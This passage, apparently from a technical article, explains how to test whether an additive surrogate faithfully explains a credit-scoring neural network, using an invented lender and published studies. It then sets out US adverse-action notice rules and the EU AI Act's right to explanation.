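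Eshbaugh made this comparison with linear models, defining a network's linearity score, λ(f), as the R² between the network's predictions and those of the best linear surrogate. In the first test, the outcome was x·sin(x) plus noise, for x between −4 and 4. The network had an R² of 0.98 against the outcome, while the surrogate and a linear model fitted directly to the data each had an R² of −0.01. The linearity score was also −0.01. However, a low linearity score does not rule out a faithful additive surrogate. This network has a single input, so one curve could copy it perfectly. For a GAM, the useful figure is the GAM's own R² against the network.

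The medical insurance network had a linearity score of 0.92, yet its surrogate predicted costs less accurately than the direct linear model did. The surrogate is less accurate than the network because it doesn't capture all of the network's behavior, but that doesn't explain why it is less accurate than another linear model. With plenty of data, the two linear models can differ only by the part of the network's error that a linear formula could correct. The gap between them is 0.11 in R², so a linear correction would then remove most of the 0.13 that the network leaves unexplained. The network may have been biased, for instance by predicting too little for expensive patients, although differences between the training and test data could also contribute. A surrogate that does clearly worse than the direct model is therefore a reason to examine the network.

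Eshbaugh's house price results show that fidelity is not enough to decide which model to trust on unfamiliar cases. The surrogate matched the network about equally well for middle incomes and for the highest tenth of incomes, which neither model had seen in training. Yet the network was more accurate for middle incomes, with a typical error of 0.52 compared with the surrogate's 0.72, and less accurate for the highest incomes, with 0.93 compared with 0.84.

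If the invented network's risk estimates are correct, its AUC is 0.79, and the surrogate and an EBM fitted to actual defaults both have 0.77. The lender might reasonably decide that a gain of 0.02 doesn't justify using a black box. If the lender keeps the network, the analyst knows that the advantage comes from something her additive model cannot express, and she should try to identify it.

### Patterns in the residuals

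The residual, f − g, is the network's output minus the surrogate's. Since a network's output contains no noise, the whole residual is a pattern that the surrogate does not capture.

The analyst first plots the residual against each column. The plots show almost nothing, because the average residual is close to zero for the self-employed, for employees, for people with a recent start and for everyone else. A decision tree that chooses one split at a time would probably miss the pattern for the same reason. She then runs FAST, the pair search that EBMs use, on the residual. It picks out self-employment and a recent start straight away:

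| | Recent start | No recent start |
|---|---|---|
| Self-employed | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| Employee | −0.2 | +0.2 |

If she adds this pair to the surrogate, its R² rises from 0.90 to 0.999. If the residual instead showed no pattern in any pair, the likely cause would be interactions among three or more facts, and she would have to report the missing share of the variance as unexplained.

If the lender insists on a chart with one bar per fact, the pair stays out, but the analyst now knows that two of the bars are probably too short.

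### Changing the inputs of the network itself

The fifth check is the most important one for a ranking. The analyst takes one column at a time, shuffles its values among the applicants, runs the original network again and records how much its output changes. She has to include the features at the bottom of the ranking, because testing only the top ones can reveal a feature that the network ignores but not one that the surrogate wrongly ranks low.

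| Fact | Average contribution in the surrogate | Mean squared change in the network, all applicants | Self-employed only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 1.0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| High debt | 0.3 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| High repayments | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Recent applications | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Recent start | 0 | 0.32 | 1.28 |
| Self-employed | 0 | 0.32 | – |

The surrogate's ranking of the features does not match how much the network relies on them. The network does not use repayments, which the surrogate ranks equal to debt. It relies more on a recent start and on self-employment, which the surrogate ranks last, than on recent applications. Among the self-employed, a recent start matters more than debt.

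Shuffling debt alone creates many applicants with high debt and low repayments, a combination that is rare in the data, so the 0.72 might reflect how the network behaves on unrealistic applicants. To check, the analyst shuffles debt and repayments together, which keeps them matched. The change is again 0.72, so the result does not depend on the unrealistic combinations. If the two figures had differed, she could only have made a claim about debt and repayments together.

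Checking the surrogate's ranking against one from SHAP or LIME is a poor substitute for running the network on changed inputs. In *Evaluating Perturbation-based Post-hoc Explainer Fidelity Using Inherently Interpretable Models*, Sun, Sudjianto and Zhang tested both methods on small ReLU networks trained on German credit data. Such a network is linear within each region of inputs, so they could read off the exact weights that applied to each applicant. For a network with 634 regions, LIME and SHAP each put fewer than one of the five most important features in the right place on average. They also disagreed with each other much more than they had on a network with 11 regions. The 634-region network had badly overfitted the data, so a lender would probably not use it. The exact weights also hold only inside one region, while LIME and SHAP average over wider changes, so part of their disagreement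 with those weights may not be error. Relying on a single quality score is no safer, because some standard measures give damaged explanations better scores.

To test a second-stage model, the analyst changes the deep features instead of the input columns. Researchers check transcoders in a similar way, by suppressing features in the original language model.

### Refitting on resampled data

Finally, the analyst draws new samples of 30,000 from the original applicants, with replacement, and refits the surrogate to each one while keeping the network fixed. Suppose that in 200 refits, missed payments rank first every time, while debt ranks second 109 times and repayments 91 times. A chart from a single fit would not show how arbitrary the order of debt and repayments is. She should report the two as a group, because their joint contribution of about 0.6 hardly varies.

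A feature can also change rank with almost no loss of fidelity. Burger used LIME's fitting procedure to explain a random forest's predictions for 250 people in the census data, varying only how he generated the artificial inputs. Drawing a second sample in the same way changed the top-ranked feature for 8 per cent of people. Shuffling all the columns within the sample changed it for 20 per cent, but the mean squared gap between surrogate and forest on nearby real people rose only from 0.0064 to 0.0066. LIME's own generator changed the top feature for 90 per cent of people and raised the gap to 0.0172. Burger does not say which ranking was right, because the test measured only how much they differed.

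A stable ranking is not necessarily correct. In the invented case, a recent start ranks near the bottom in all 200 refits. Refits with one method also understate the Rashomon effect, so the analyst should include at least one other kind of additive model. If the lender retrains its network, she has to start again from the first check.

After all six checks, the analyst may write, "Across all applicants, a missed payment affects the network's score more than any other fact we tested, and high debt comes second," because the evidence for this comes from the network. She may not write, "How recently an applicant started work has no effect on our decisions." The surrogate's chart seems to support that claim, but the network's behavior contradicts it.

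### What US lenders must tell applicants

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, explained how this applies to opaque models in its circular *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022). A lender must give all the principal reasons, however complex its model is, and under the official interpretations of Regulation B these must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". It need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A note to the circular adds that explanations fitted after the fact only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate them.

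The CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025, along with 66 other documents, in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). The Federal Register notice gives general reasons, such as reducing the burden on companies, and does not dispute what the circular says about the law. It also says the withdrawal may not be final and that the bureau is cutting back its enforcement.

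The duty to give reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, so it survived the withdrawal. The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, with effect from 21 July. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary, *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, the main changes are to the definitions of discrimination and discouragement and to the rules on lending programmes for disadvantaged groups, not to the duty to give reasons. Lenders in late 2026 therefore still have to give specific reasons, but without the bureau's guidance on complex models.

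In November 2026 the advocacy group Better Markets complained that new AI guidance from the OCC, another bank regulator, does not address unexplained loan refusals (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026, *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*). From 1 January 2027, a Colorado law will require banks to show customers all the data an AI system used to refuse them (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*).

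Nothing in these US rules forbids a lender to find its reasons with a surrogate, but they have to be the network's reasons. Suppose a self-employed applicant to the invented lender started work recently, has missed a payment and has made several recent applications, but has low debt and low repayments. The network's output is −0.6, so the lender refuses. The surrogate's output is −1.4, which would have meant approval, and its only points against the applicant are the missed payment and the applications. Changing one fact at a time in the network gives a different list:

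| Change | Effect on the network's output |
|---|---|
| No missed payment | −2.0 |
| No recent start | −1.6 |
| Employee instead of self-employed | −1.0 |
| No recent applications | −0.4 |

A notice based on the surrogate would leave out the second most important reason. That seems to breach the rule against omitting a principal reason, and the applicant would not learn about the only problem that time alone would fix. Notices to all the other self-employed applicants this lender refuses, who make up about one in six refusals, would have the same fault, because none of them would have been refused without the recent start. The surrogate also misleads refused employees by giving their repayments as much weight as their debt, although the network never uses repayments.

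The lender could instead take its reasons from the network by making these changes for each refused applicant. Each reason would then be one that affected the score, but the lender would still have to decide how to describe reasons that work jointly, such as self-employment and a recent start.

### The right to explanation in the EU

Article 86 of the EU AI Act, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, covers decisions that an organisation bases on a high-risk AI system's output. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects, a person who believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness count as high-risk, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system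 rules* (2026).

It is unclear whether a refused borrower can use this right yet. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date, but in July 2026 *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, does not list Article 86 among them. Under the amended EU AI Act's *Entry into Force and Application*, Article 86 is outside the postponed sections, so read literally, it has applied since August 2026. But the postponed sections include the rules that define a high-risk system, so one could argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027 and that the right cannot apply before then.

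Article 86 is also less precise than the US rules. It requires an explanation of the main elements of the decision, not the factors that the model actually scored, and it sets no test of accuracy. A surrogate might explain the network's general role well enough, and its reasons might be adequate for applicants in groups where they have passed the ablation check. But the recent start was surely a main element of the decision for the self-employed applicant, and an explanation that omits it would be clear but hardly meaningful.
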